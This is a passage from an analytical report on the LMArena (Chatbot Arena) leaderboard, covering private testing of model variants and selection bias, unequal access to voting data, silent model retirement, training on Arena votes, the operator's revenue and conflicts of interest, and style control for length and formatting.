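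The researchers applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models on fixed tests. Of 394 leads that one developer's model held over the next model down, 391 were too small to be convincing even if nobody had tested in secret, so hidden testing matters most for the other three. One of these was the top-ranked model's lead. Under the researchers' main assumptions, it would still have been convincing if the model had been selected from 13 to 17 hidden variants, but not from 27.

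### What the audit found

Singh and colleagues combined several sources that together covered 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 providers. These records could not show private testing, because the platform removed battles with private variants before it released its data, so the researchers looked for private variants on the live site. From January to March 2025, their automated program collected 5,864 battles, about 150 a day, and asked the models who they were and who had trained them. It voted only for ties, and the platform discards votes from battles in which a model reveals its identity.

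"The Leaderboard Illusion" counted 27 private variants from Meta on the main board, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. Smaller developers such as Reka had one each, and academic laboratories had none. Meta had another 16 on the separate board for models that handle images, for a total of 43. Meta tested its variants, which had code names such as "kronus", "gaia" and "flywheel", in the run-up to its release of Llama 4 in April 2025.

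A model's answers about who made it are imperfect evidence. Some of LMArena's experimental systems, which passed prompts on to other companies' models, gave answers that identified them as ChatGPT. The researchers recognised those systems by their names, but could not identify 14 other private models. The evidence on Meta is fairly strong, since many of the variants named Meta or its Llama models dozens of times. The comparison between companies is weaker because the three months included Meta's preparations for a major launch, and a developer between launches would have had less to test.

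The audit also cannot show how Meta used the results. The best-of-N calculation needs the number of candidates for one release, and some of the 27 may have been early experiments or candidates for different models. Outsiders also don't know how much weight Meta gave to Arena scores when it chose which version to publish. If all 27 had been equally good candidates for the same release, with 3,000 votes each, luck would have added about 13 points to the top score. Meta's published entry, a chat-tuned version that differed from the model it released, took second place. The NeurIPS 2025 abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* still includes the number 27 and the second-place ranking but no longer names Meta.

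Singh and colleagues suspect that other developers had been testing in parallel for longer. They cite a week in November 2024 when a Gemini model from Google took first place on the 14th, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o replaced it on the 20th, and another Gemini model regained the lead on the 21st. They think it unlikely that Google could have topped the board twice in a week without testing several variants at once. That seems plausible, but the sequence doesn't show how many variants either company tested or whether the order was due to luck.

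The authors had a commercial reason to find fault with the leaderboard. Eight of the 13 worked at Cohere or its research arm, Cohere Labs, and some had submitted the company's models, which competed with those of Meta, Google and OpenAI. They disclose this in the paper and explain that the study grew out of a complaint. In late 2024 they noticed that Cohere's Aya Expanse seemed to appear in fewer battles than proprietary models, and they learned about parallel private testing when they asked the organisers why. However, they published the code names with sample replies and invited developers to correct any mistakes.

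### Two tests on the live site

Singh and colleagues could not see Meta's private scores, so they tried the strategy themselves in March 2025 with models from Cohere's Aya Vision family. They first submitted two identical copies of the smaller model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the platform that they were the same. They then compared two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had been serious candidates for release:

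| Entry | Arena score | 95% margin on either side |
|---|---|---|
| Aya-Vision-8B, first copy | 1052 | 21 to 22 points |
| Aya-Vision-8B, identical second copy | 1069 | 19 to 23 points |
| Aya-Vision-32B, first variant | 1097 | 25 to 29 points |
| Aya-Vision-32B, second variant | 1059 | 18 to 23 points |

Four other models ranked between the identical copies, and nine ranked between the two larger variants.

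In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that the researchers had left out the confidence intervals, which appear in the revised paper. It argued that the identical copies' intervals overlap, so the difference in their scores was ordinary statistical noise.

This is correct, and the best-of-N calculation also assumes it. Margins of about 21 points correspond to a standard error of about 11, so two identical copies should differ by about 12 points on average, and by 17 or more in roughly a quarter of such tests. The 17-point gap is therefore unremarkable. But a developer free to choose between the copies would publish 1069 rather than 1052 and gain from the noise. A confidence interval does not account for choosing a score because it is high.

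The larger models differed by 38 points. Their intervals also overlap slightly, but luck alone would produce a gap that large in only about 3% of such comparisons. The two variants were probably not equally good at winning votes, in which case the test mostly shows the benefit of finding a better variant and only partly the benefit of luck. The researchers describe the two scores as "the extreme ends" of the models' results, so the gap may be larger than a typical one.

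These tests covered only two pairs of models, so they cannot establish how much developers usually gain. Singh and colleagues kept them small to avoid taking more of the voters' time.

### The disputed 100 points

The most quoted number in the dispute came from a simulation by Singh and colleagues. They recorded the best measured score in a family of variants with an average true score of 1200, as the number of variants rose from zero to 50. In their revision of 12 May 2025, a summary box gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, but the main text and an appendix give about 50 points from 20. Under the same assumptions, more variants cannot produce a smaller gain, so at least one figure must be wrong.

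The formula suggests that a gain of 50 points from 20 variants is more believable than a gain of 100 points from 10. Gaining 50 points from 20 variants requires measured scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points (50 divided by c_20, which is 1.87). Gaining 100 points from 10 variants requires a standard deviation of about 65. One variant a standard deviation above the average and another the same distance below it would then be 130 points apart, and voters would prefer the better one in 68% of battles. That is a large gap for final candidates that the researchers describe as performing at similar overall levels.

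LMArena rejected the simulation altogether. It said the original graph only drew random numbers from a bell curve with an arbitrarily chosen width, and that this width determined the result. The revised paper describes a fuller procedure, in which the researchers simulated battles and used the Bradley–Terry model to estimate scores from them. But they still had to assume how much the variants truly differ, and nobody outside the companies has the data to check that assumption.

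The operator also ran its own simulation, starting from real Arena data, and described it in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*. It entered many identical variants and measured how far the best score exceeded the true one. With 50 variants and 3,000 votes, the excess was around 11 points. The formula gives 14. Ties may explain much of the difference, because they make results vary less. If 30% of battles ended in ties, the 14 points would shrink to about 12.

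LMArena's 11 points and the 50 in Singh and colleagues' audit measure different things, so both numbers can be right. LMArena calculated how far the winner's score would exceed its true score if all the variants were equal, while the audit calculated how far it would exceed the average variant's score if the variants differed. If the 20 simulated variants had 3,000 votes each, luck would account for only about 3 of the 50 points, and the other 47 would come from real differences in the ability to win votes.

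Singh and colleagues call the whole 50 points bias and argue that the bias remains even with unlimited votes. With unlimited votes, however, the winner's score would be exactly right for that model, and the remaining gap would reflect only that the developer had found a variant better than its average one. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operator replies that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose. The operator has the better argument here, provided that voters favor useful answers and not just pleasing ones.

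LMArena also overstates its case when it claims that only substantial improvements raise a score noticeably. Its technical note assumes at least 3,000 votes per model, but according to its public reply, it used to list models it had tested before release once they had 2,000 votes. With that many votes each, the top scorer among 50 equally good variants would still score about 17 points too high by luck. New votes would reduce this error over time, but developers and journalists quote the score on launch day, when the error is largest.

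In another of the audit's simulations, a developer whose models are weaker on average tests several, enters the best, and outranks a developer that has stronger models on average but enters only one. If the first developer's entry really is better, the ranking is right about the two models people can use. But it misleads readers who take it as a sign of which company builds better models in general, and it is unfair to the second developer if nobody told it that it could also test several models and enter the best.

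### What developers knew about the rules

Singh and colleagues said that an unstated policy let a few preferred providers test many variants. LMArena replied that its policy had been public since 1 March 2024 and applied to everyone. The rules that LMSYS (2024) published on that date do describe private testing, and they also let developers withdraw a model midway.

The right to test many variants at once was harder to find. In its reply to the audit, LMArena promised that a future version of the policy would "explicitly state" that all providers could do this. A later version, *Chatbot Arena Policy*, includes that statement, provided the platform has enough capacity. The audit was therefore wrong to treat private testing as secret, but its criticism about the number of variants had some merit.

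On equal access, LMArena said that larger laboratories test more models because they build more. It added that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as it had for xAI or OpenAI. That figure shows that a company that asked could get access, but it is weaker evidence about which companies knew to ask, because Cohere had never tested a private variant before the researchers began their experiments, and some of the nine were part of the audit. The Decoder reported that LMArena let developers decide how many variants to test and tried to meet their requests within its capacity. Even under equal rules, a company that can afford to train and run 27 variants benefits more than a university group with one.

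The operator also argued that developers cannot just report their highest test score, because it publishes a score only for the model that a developer releases. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025), the software developer and blogger Simon Willison found this disappointing because it did not address the objection that interested him most, that a company can test dozens of models and release whichever scores highest. The rule prevents a company from attaching a test score to a different model, but the company can still use test scores to choose which model to release. Willison wanted a footnote beside the top model giving the number of variants its developer had tested and the scores of those it did not release, so that he could judge whether the company had a consistently strong family of models or one lucky entry.

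### Five recommendations and the rules of 2026

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations and sent them to the operator before they published the audit. Arena's policy of 30 April 2026 adopts one of them in full:

| Recommendation | Arena's rule in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested, permanently | Arena sends the scores of unreleased models privately to their developers |
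| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time per developer | Developers may test several, within the platform's capacity, and the policy gives no number |
| Remove open and proprietary models at equal rates | Arena reserves the right to retire models and sets no such balance |
| Choose battles that most reduce uncertainty in the ranking | Public models usually have equal chances, with more battles for new and leading ones |
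| List every model that has been retired | Arena keeps a public list |

The first two concern selective publication, and Arena has accepted neither. Its rules are much stricter for models that people can already use. Once Arena starts to test one, the developer can't stop the test, and Arena publishes the score whatever it is. The developer of an unreleased model can withdraw it midway, and there is no public record of even a completed test unless the model is released. A developer that wants to avoid an embarrassing score can therefore test in private first.

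Arena has done more about luck. In 2025, LMArena planned to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The 2026 policy applies a preliminary label to every model that went through anonymous testing. This is an improvement because testing ten variants produces most of the excess from luck that testing fifty would. But the newer policy requires only "enough" fresh votes and does not specify whether the early votes still count toward the score. If they do, an equal number of fresh votes would remove only half of that excess.

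Developers may also receive a private result after as few as 1,000 votes. With fewer votes, luck has more influence on which variant a developer chooses. If 27 equally good variants each received 1,000 votes, the highest score would be 22 points too high, compared with 13 points if each received 3,000. The preliminary label warns readers about this only if they see it.

The policy also requires developers that offer a new model on Arena before its general release to confirm in writing that it is identical to the one they intend to release. Arena removes the entry if the two differ. This safeguards against substitution, but a developer can comply and still have chosen the model from among 27.

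Publishing every score would give readers the most information, but it might put developers off testing at all. Users would then lose their early look at new models, and developers would lose feedback while they can still fix problems. Singh and colleagues accept that there are good reasons for private tests, so they ask for a limit rather than a ban. Publishing only the number of variants would reveal less about a company's plans, and readers could multiply c_N by the standard error to get a rough upper limit on the contribution of luck. If a developer had tested 27 variants with 3,000 votes each, readers would know to be suspicious of a 10-point lead at launch and to treat a 60-point lead as mostly real.

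Yang and Chen warn that a count of variants is not enough if the developer builds new ones in response to earlier results, because their method assumes a fixed set of candidates. They suggest either asking for a record of how the developer settled on its candidates before it saw any scores, or confirming the winner on new data. For Arena, the second option would mean calculating a released model's score only from votes cast after the developer chose it. Lucky early votes would then no longer inflate the score, and nobody would need to know how many variants had lost, but the score would take a few days or weeks to become precise.

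Developers would still learn from private tests. Under the 2026 policy, Arena shares conversations from these tests with developers to help them improve their models, so each round of variants can also supply training material for the next.

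## Who gets the voting data, and who pays for the leaderboard

A developer whose model takes part in battles receives the prompts that visitors type, because the model needs them to answer. The same population will ask the developer's next model similar things and judge its answers, so prompts from earlier battles help the developer prepare, as past papers help a student prepare for an exam. A developer can train on them, write new examples that resemble them, or use them to decide how much code or Russian text to include in the next round of training.

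Some developers receive much more of this data than others. A company that runs a model on its own servers sees every prompt sent to that model. If a third party hosts the model, as often happens with open models, the developer may have to rely on public data or request a 20% sample from its own battles, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Developers can also collect more prompts by testing more private variants. When Singh and colleagues went from one variant to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

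Under Arena's 2026 policy, up to 80% of battles could send a visitor's prompt to an unreleased model. The policy requires every battle to include at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles to be between two public models.

### How the platform divided its traffic

Singh and colleagues estimated each developer's share of the data from the number of battles its models appeared in between January 2024 and March 2025. OpenAI received 20.4% and Google 19.2%. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8%, which was 68 times the combined share of leading academic and non-profit laboratories such as Stanford and the Allen Institute for AI.

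These shares add up to 100% across all developers, but each battle sends the same prompt to two models. OpenAI's models could therefore have received the prompts from up to 41% of battles, if they never faced each other.

The researchers also compared proprietary models with two kinds of open model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, while the fully open-source group consists of models with licences that the researchers classed as open source. If all the other models in the audit were proprietary, the averages per model are as follows:

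| Type of model | Models | Share of data | Average per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 119 | 61.4% | 0.52% |
| Open-weight | 83 | 29.7% | 0.36% |
| Fully open-source | 41 | 8.9% | 0.22% |

A typical proprietary model thus received about 1.4 times as much data as a typical open-weight model. This advantage is smaller than a comparison of one company's 20.4% share with 83 models' combined 29.7% suggests, because much of OpenAI's and Google's lead came from having many models on the platform.

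LMArena objected to the audit's earlier claim that open-source models made up only 8.8% of the leaderboard. It put the share of open models at 40.9% and said the researchers had left out open-weight models such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. The revised audit lists open-source and open-weight models separately, and their shares add up to 38.6%. The two totals are close, and the remaining disagreement is mostly about which models to call open.

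### Who appeared most often

A model's sampling rate is the percentage of a day's battles it appears in. Singh and colleagues observed the highest daily rate that any single model from each developer reached in early 2025. Google and OpenAI both peaked at 34%, xAI at 22% and Meta at 17.9%. Reka, a small developer, had the lowest peak, at 3.3%.

These peaks are rough, because the researchers collected only about 5,800 battles over three months and then picked each company's highest day. A model with a constant true rate of 26% could easily reach 34% on its luckiest day in such a sample. Luck can't explain a tenfold gap between companies, but a peak is a poor guide to an ordinary day, especially if the peak fell just after a launch.

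LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. This is a sensible policy for a free chat service, but it also gives developers already near the top more of the prompts that could help them stay there.

### Retired models and changing prompts

Developers stop receiving prompts when the platform retires their models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles without notice to their developers, while the platform's code listed only 47 as retired. The platform had good reasons to retire some of them, since every battle with an obsolete model uses a vote that could help rank a new one. Its rules allowed retirement after 3,000 votes if newer models in the same series "and/or" cheaper and better rivals were available, so outsiders could not tell whether one of these conditions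 was enough.

Retirement affected 80% of proprietary models, 87.8% of open-weight ones and 89% of fully open-source ones. The audit also states that 64% of the silently retired models were open. That would be about 131 models, more than the 124 open models it counts elsewhere, so the three separate rates are safer to rely on.

Removing a model can distort the scores of those that remain if visitors' prompts later change. Suppose model B beats model D in 90% of battles about writing but in only 20% of battles about code, and that the first half of the prompts are about writing and the second half are about code. If both models stay throughout, B wins 55% of their battles, which corresponds to a lead of 35 points. If the platform retires D before the coding prompts arrive, B keeps its 90% record and a lead of 382 points.

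D then looks far weaker than it would if it were tested on the current mix of prompts. B may also overtake a third model, A, because B keeps all its easy wins over D and never faces D on code. Arena's weighting for uneven pairings can't correct this, because there are no coding battles between B and D to weight.

The win rates of 90% and 20% come from a simulation by Singh and colleagues with four models (A to D), 2,000 battles and two kinds of task. Retiring D halfway through lowered A and D in the ranking and raised B and C, compared with a simulation in which all four stayed.

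Prompts on the real platform did change, with the share in languages other than English rising from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian alone went from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. But few real models would go from winning 90% of their battles against a rival to winning 20%, and a leaderboard with hundreds of models has many more links between them than the simulation did. The simulation shows that the problem can occur, but it doesn't measure how far any real model's rank moved.

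### What training on the data can do

Singh and colleagues also tested how much a developer could gain from the data. They trained three versions of a 7B model (one with seven billion weights) from Cohere, where many of the researchers worked. Each version was trained on about 166,000 examples, in 1,300 steps of 128. The versions differed only in the share of examples that came from Arena battles, which was 0%, 30% or 70%. The rest came from Cohere's own collection, which covered general instructions, mathematics, code and several languages.

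The researchers tested the results on ArenaHard, a set of 500 challenging English prompts that the platform's team selected from users' requests. OpenAI's GPT-4o acted as the judge and compared each version's answers with those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers also gave all three versions the multiple-choice test MMLU:

| Training data from Arena | Win rate against Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
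|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The audit's headline gain of 112% is the relative increase in win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%. If the same win rates held in human battles, the gain would be worth about 200 Arena points. Most of the gain came from the first 30% of Arena data. Singh and colleagues consider the experiment conservative because they did not try to find the best mixture and some companies may have five to ten times as much Arena data.

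LMArena replied that the result is not reliable evidence about its leaderboard, because ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge instead of human votes. The number of prompts is a minor problem, since a gain of 26 percentage points on 500 prompts is far too large to be luck.

The AI judge is a more serious problem. Rankings on ArenaHard correlate 98.6% with rankings from human battles, but that figure might not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena data. Arena also reported in September 2026 that AI judges pick their own answers 70% more often than people do. If the Arena examples included many answers from OpenAI's models, the training may have taught Cohere's model to write in a way that GPT-4o rates highly.

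Singh and colleagues interpret the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the gains were specific to Arena, but the scores are weak evidence for this. A multiple-choice test doesn't measure whether a model writes clearer explanations or better-organised letters, so a model that had become more helpful to everyone could have had the same MMLU score. Open-ended requests from people who don't use Arena would have made a better comparison.

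The experiment makes it very plausible that a developer could gain from Arena data, but does not show that any company did. Singh and colleagues think companies probably use the data because a high rank is worth so much to them.

### Memorised prompts or familiar ones

Developers can use old prompts to prepare good answers in case the same prompts come up again. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-message conversations that Cohere received from the platform between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing repeated prompts shrank the monthly collections by 20.1% on average, and by 26.5% in March. Some of the repeats may have come from visitors who tried the same riddle on several pairs of models.

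Repetition from one month to the next matters more to a developer that trains on old prompts. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, and 9% appeared again in identical or nearly identical wording. Cohere saw only part of the traffic, so a company with a larger share would probably have found more repeats.

Even so, memorised answers alone would raise a model's score fairly little. If a model that normally wins half its battles has prepared for 9% of the prompts and wins 70% of those, its overall win rate rises to 51.8%, or about 13 Arena points. This could change the order of closely ranked models, but it is far less than the roughly 200 points suggested by the training experiment. Most of the larger gain probably came from learning what kinds of request to expect and what kinds of answer do well.

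This broader learning may not carry over to other users. The platform limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which excluded long contracts and reports. A public sample of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. A company could therefore gain points on Arena with training that does little for its customers who upload long documents.

### The operator trains on its own votes

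In October 2026, the operator published stronger evidence that its data can raise a model's score with human voters. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used about 5 million Arena votes to improve FLUX.2-dev, Black Forest Labs' image generator with public weights. All six authors work at Arena, and they include its founders.

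The researchers trained a reward model, a program that predicts which images voters will prefer. They then used FLUX.2-dev to generate 24 images for each of many Arena prompts and adjusted it to produce more images like those with the highest predicted scores.

This method barely helped when used alone. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash chose the trained model's images over the original's only 50.7% of the time. The predicted scores kept rising during training, but image quality soon stopped improving and then declined, which is a clear case of Goodhart's law. The trained model made its images more attractive but left out things included in the prompt.

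Ban and colleagues therefore added checklists. For each training prompt, an AI model wrote about 18 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the logo was round or whether the requested name was legible. Other questions penalised unwanted additions when the prompt called for a strict result. Even so, training led the model to insert garbled text and to drift towards photographs when the user wanted another style. In one case, it produced a realistic image when asked for a picture in the style of the children's illustrator Elsa Beskow. The researchers then trained a second version, which earned no extra reward for pleasing images if they had these faults, and averaged the two versions' weights.

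The trained version of FLUX.2-dev scored 1202 on the live leaderboard, against 1133 for the original. By the rating formula, voters should prefer the new version in about 60% of direct comparisons. Arena announced that the training had pushed FLUX.2-dev to second place on its image leaderboard, but it was second only among open models, behind the original Ideogram 4 at 1204. In the researchers' own snapshot from 4 September, three proprietary models scored between 1232 and 1261, and Microsoft had announced second place for its own model in August. The researchers also trained a version of Ideogram 4, which scored 1224.

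The paper also gives an idea of how much a larger collection of votes is worth. The researchers repeated an earlier stage of the training with reward models based on different numbers of votes, and had Gemini compare the results with the original:

| Votes used for the reward model | Win rate against the original FLUX.2-dev |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 53.7% |
| 100,000 | 60.7% |
| 500,000 | 61.1% |
| 5.6 million | 64.2% |

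About three-quarters of the final lead over 50% came from the first 100,000 votes. A company with millions of votes still has an advantage, but a small developer with a good sample could get much of the benefit. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small gain from 100,000 to 500,000 votes may be partly luck.

### Better images, overfitting or both

A higher score after training on a leaderboard's own votes could mean the images are better, or it could mean the model has overfitted by learning peculiarities of the leaderboard that don't matter elsewhere. The evidence on FLUX.2-dev suggests that most of the gain is general and some may be specific to Arena.

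Ban and colleagues tested the final model on 791 prompts from outside the platform. With Gemini as the judge, it beat the original in 60.1% of comparisons, down from 66.0% on Arena prompts. On the Arena scale, its lead fell from 115 points to 71, so about three-fifths of the gain remained. The researchers think the gain shrank because the outside prompts were simpler and left less room for improvement, but overfitting would produce the same pattern.

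They also repeated the training with PickScore, a publicly available reward model based on human votes from another project. With Gemini as the judge, the version trained on Arena votes beat the original model in 66.0% of comparisons, and the PickScore version beat it in 62.6%. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the judge, the PickScore version did better, at 62.3% to 57.2%. Arena's votes were therefore not essential to the improvement. But both versions were trained on Arena prompts, so this comparison can't rule out that the model adapted to what Arena's visitors ask for.

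A better test would vary the prompts and the judges separately. Arena voters and people who have never voted on Arena, including designers who need images for their work, would compare images from the trained model and the original without knowing which was which. Both groups would judge images for Arena prompts and for prompts from elsewhere.

If the win rate stayed near 60% in all four combinations, the images would be better in general. If it fell whenever the prompts came from elsewhere, that would suggest the model had adapted to Arena's requests, and if it fell whenever outsiders judged, that would suggest it had adapted to Arena voters' tastes. A third model, trained the same way on outside prompts and votes, would help measure the overfitting. If it matched the Arena-trained model everywhere except on Arena, the difference there would be the part of the gain that other users do not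 share.

### Who pays

Arena doesn't pay visitors for their votes, and it sells analysis based on them. Its commercial service, AI Evaluations, began in September 2025 and gives AI laboratories and other companies detailed information about how models perform. According to the investment-data firm Preqin, customers can also get representative samples of user feedback.

The business grew quickly. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the company raised $100 million in May 2025 and another $150 million in January 2026, when investors valued it at $1.7 billion. Its annualised revenue (the current pace of sales projected over a full year) was $30 million at the time of the January round, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

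By June, Arena had passed $100 million on the same measure. In October it raised another $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation, in a round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures. The Next Web noted that customers pay by usage, so revenue could fall quickly if large laboratories ordered fewer evaluations.

Arena also has its own product, Max, a router released in February 2026 that sends each prompt to the model it predicts will answer best. Sacra reports that Arena trains Max on millions of community votes. In October, Arena announced a new version for longer tasks and said that it matched the best models on Agent Arena, the company's own leaderboard for such tasks, at 37% lower cost. Arena therefore designed both the product and the test it cites as evidence of the product's quality.

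### The conflict of interest

Arena earns money from companies whose models it ranks. Credit-rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest, because bond issuers usually pay for their own ratings. There is no public evidence that a payment has ever changed a model's place on Arena, and a proven case would badly damage Arena's business, which depends on trust.

A more likely danger is that the operator will write its rules to suit its customers. It could limit private variants or publish all their scores, as Singh and colleagues recommended, but large developers would probably object. The written rules allowing private testing date from March 2024, about 18 months before the paid service began, so revenue can't explain why the platform first allowed it. But revenue gives the company a reason to keep those rules. The paid service could also make it easier to tune models to voters' tastes,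 because a detailed report on why a model loses battles can help a developer fix real faults or learn what pleases voters.

In its June post on revenue, Arena said that votes help sustain "a free and independent platform" and that it evaluates models transparently. In its October funding announcement, which IT之家 quoted in Chinese, the company argued that the world needs a neutral third party to check how AI behaves in real use, and presented itself as starting to fill that role. The practical case for selling services to laboratories is that someone has to pay for hundreds of millions of free conversations with expensive models.

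Arena also offers some safeguards. It published its ranking software in December 2025 and a full history of its leaderboards in April 2026, and it funds outside research on evaluation. Its rule against stopping the test of a public model also applies to paying developers. Arena says in its 2026 policy that anyone can audit the leaderboard with the data it has released.

That last claim is too strong, because Arena releases only a fraction of its data. Outsiders can check that the software calculates the right scores from a given set of votes, but not how the company chose all the battles, which private variants it tested, or what information each customer bought. Arena could address much of the concern by publishing every developer's share of battles and describing the data each one receives. For Max and for models it has trained itself, it could ask an outside group to choose the tasks and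 run the comparison.

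## Length, formatting and the chat-tuned Llama 4

Arena's voters tend to prefer long answers to short ones, and headings, bullet points and bold text help a little too. Developers who study the votes soon notice this, and training a model to write this way is much easier than making it more knowledgeable. Since 2024, Arena's operator has published scores that adjust for length and formatting. In April 2025, Meta entered a model tuned to voters' tastes. It ranked high, but its rank was a poor guide to the model people could download.

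### Why longer answers win

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, runs a rival leaderboard called SEAL Showdown. It sometimes asks people chatting with one model to compare that model's answer with another's. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer 2,000 tokens longer than the other won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. These figures are unadjusted, so part of the gap may exist because better models also write more.

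Longer answers are often more useful. If someone asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper, a two-line answer might name a cleaning product, while a longer one also warns against hot water and explains what to do if the stain remains after the first attempt. Most battles on Arena last a single exchange, so voters benefit more from an answer that also covers their next question. Headings and numbered steps help a reader keep her place while she works on the stain.

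But voters also reward length that doesn't help them. A voter can skim two answers and choose the one that looks more thorough, whereas someone who relies on a model all day has to read the padding. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and AI models judge answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short, even though factual errors are worse for most purposes.

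Two of Scale AI's results suggest that appearances influence voters. Its users preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that people take the delay as a sign of deeper thought, but it also warns that slow answers may be better in some way it did not measure. OpenAI's o3 often left out Markdown, the simple code that chat applications turn into headings, lists and bold text, so its answers appeared as plain text. When Scale AI adjusted for Markdown alone, o3 rose from 9th to 5th place among 13 entries. Plain text can be harder to read, so voters had some reason to mark it down, but a short instruction to the model might have fixed the problem.

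### How style control works

In the summer of 2024, users of Chatbot Arena wondered why GPT-4o mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, ranked so high, and why Anthropic's Claude models ranked so low. In response, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, a statistical adjustment that estimates how much length and formatting affect votes and removes that effect from the scores.

The calculation starts with counts. For both answers in a battle, LMSYS counts the tokens, headings, lists and pieces of bold text. It then turns each pair of counts into a relative difference:

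(count in A − count in B) / (count in A + count in B)

A pair of answers with 520 and 500 tokens gets a length difference of 0.02, while a pair with 40 and 20 tokens gets 0.33. Both pairs differ by 20 tokens, but a reader would notice the difference only in the second. LMSYS then normalises these differences to put the four features on a common scale. Normalising usually makes one unit equal to one standard deviation, roughly a typical difference between two answers.

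Next comes the Bradley–Terry calculation, which is a form of logistic regression, a standard method for predicting outcomes with two possible values. In the ordinary version, each battle is a row of data with a 1 for the model on the left, a −1 for the model on the right and a 0 for every other model. The regression finds the model strengths, written β, that best fit the recorded wins and losses. Style control adds four terms to the same equation:

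P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

Here z₁ to z₄ are the normalised differences in length, lists, headings and bold text, and γ₁ to γ₄ are the weights that voters seem to give them. The regression estimates these weights together with each model's strength, β. Because every model has its own β, the weights depend on how results vary within each pair of models. For example, if A beats B more often on prompts where A's answer is unusually long, length gets a positive weight.

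The style-controlled score is β alone, converted to the Arena scale. It estimates how a model would do if its answers matched its opponents' in length and amount of formatting.

LMSYS published these weights, which convert to Arena points when multiplied by about 174:

| Feature | Weight with all four features | In Arena points | Weight without length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 43 | – |
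| Lists | 0.031 | 5 | 0.111 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 4 | 0.044 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 3 | 0.056 |

Length matters far more than the three formatting features combined. When the regression leaves length out, the formatting weights add up to 0.211 (last column) instead of 0.074. Long answers usually contain more lists and headings, so about two-thirds of the apparent preference for formatting was a preference for length.

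If two equally strong models write answers of 600 and 300 tokens, the relative difference in length is 300/900, or 0.33. If that is one standard deviation, the longer answer should win with probability 1/(1 + e^−0.249), which is 56%. The ordinary calculation would give the wordier model a 43-point lead. Style control attributes the lead to length and gives both models the same score.

### A correction first made for AI judges

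LMSYS borrowed the idea from automatic testing. AlpacaEval, an early test of chat models, used an AI judge to compare a model's answers with those of a reference model. The judge favoured long answers, so a developer could raise a model's score by making it wordier. In 2024 Yann Dubois and colleagues introduced length-controlled AlpacaEval, which estimates what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been the same length.

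The two corrections measure length differently. AlpacaEval divides the difference in length by its standard deviation and applies tanh, which flattens large values. A difference of one standard deviation counts as 0.76 and a difference of two as 0.96, so length beyond that adds almost nothing. This method also treats a pair of answers with 20 and 40 tokens the same as a pair with 500 and 520, which LMSYS wanted to avoid.

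Replacing human voters with AI judges would not remove the problem. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges put style ahead of factual accuracy, as hurried voters may too.

### Which models moved in August 2024

LMSYS published rankings with and without the adjustment, for all prompts and for a harder subset. Models whose scores were too close to separate shared a rank:

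| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | stayed 1st | stayed 1st |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5th to 2nd | 2nd to 3rd |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6th to 4th | 2nd to 1st |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16th to 10th | 14th to 7th |
| Llama 3.1 405B | stayed 6th | 4th to 3rd |
| GPT-4o mini | 6th to 11th | 4th to 11th |
| Grok-2 mini | 6th to 18th | 5th to 13th |

Two small models, GPT-4o mini and xAI's Grok-2 mini, fell the most in the table. Before the adjustment, they shared 6th place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models of the time. The result supports users who suspected that presentation was making up for weaker content. It doesn't show that OpenAI or xAI set out to exploit the voters, because a model can pick up a wordy style from ordinary training on human preferences.

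In its summary, LMSYS wrote that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially after controlling for style, but in its own results the model stayed 6th overall and climbed one place on hard prompts. ChatGPT-4o stayed first, so style was not the reason it led the leaderboard.

Claude 3 Opus rose mostly because of the adjustment for formatting. Adjusting for length alone raised it only from 16th to 14th, but adjusting for formatting alone raised it to 8th. A feature with a small average effect can still greatly change the rank of a model that rarely uses it, especially where scores are close together. Some of the rise to 8th was an overcorrection, because leaving out length makes the formatting weights too large. With both adjustments, Opus came 10th.

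### From a second column to the default

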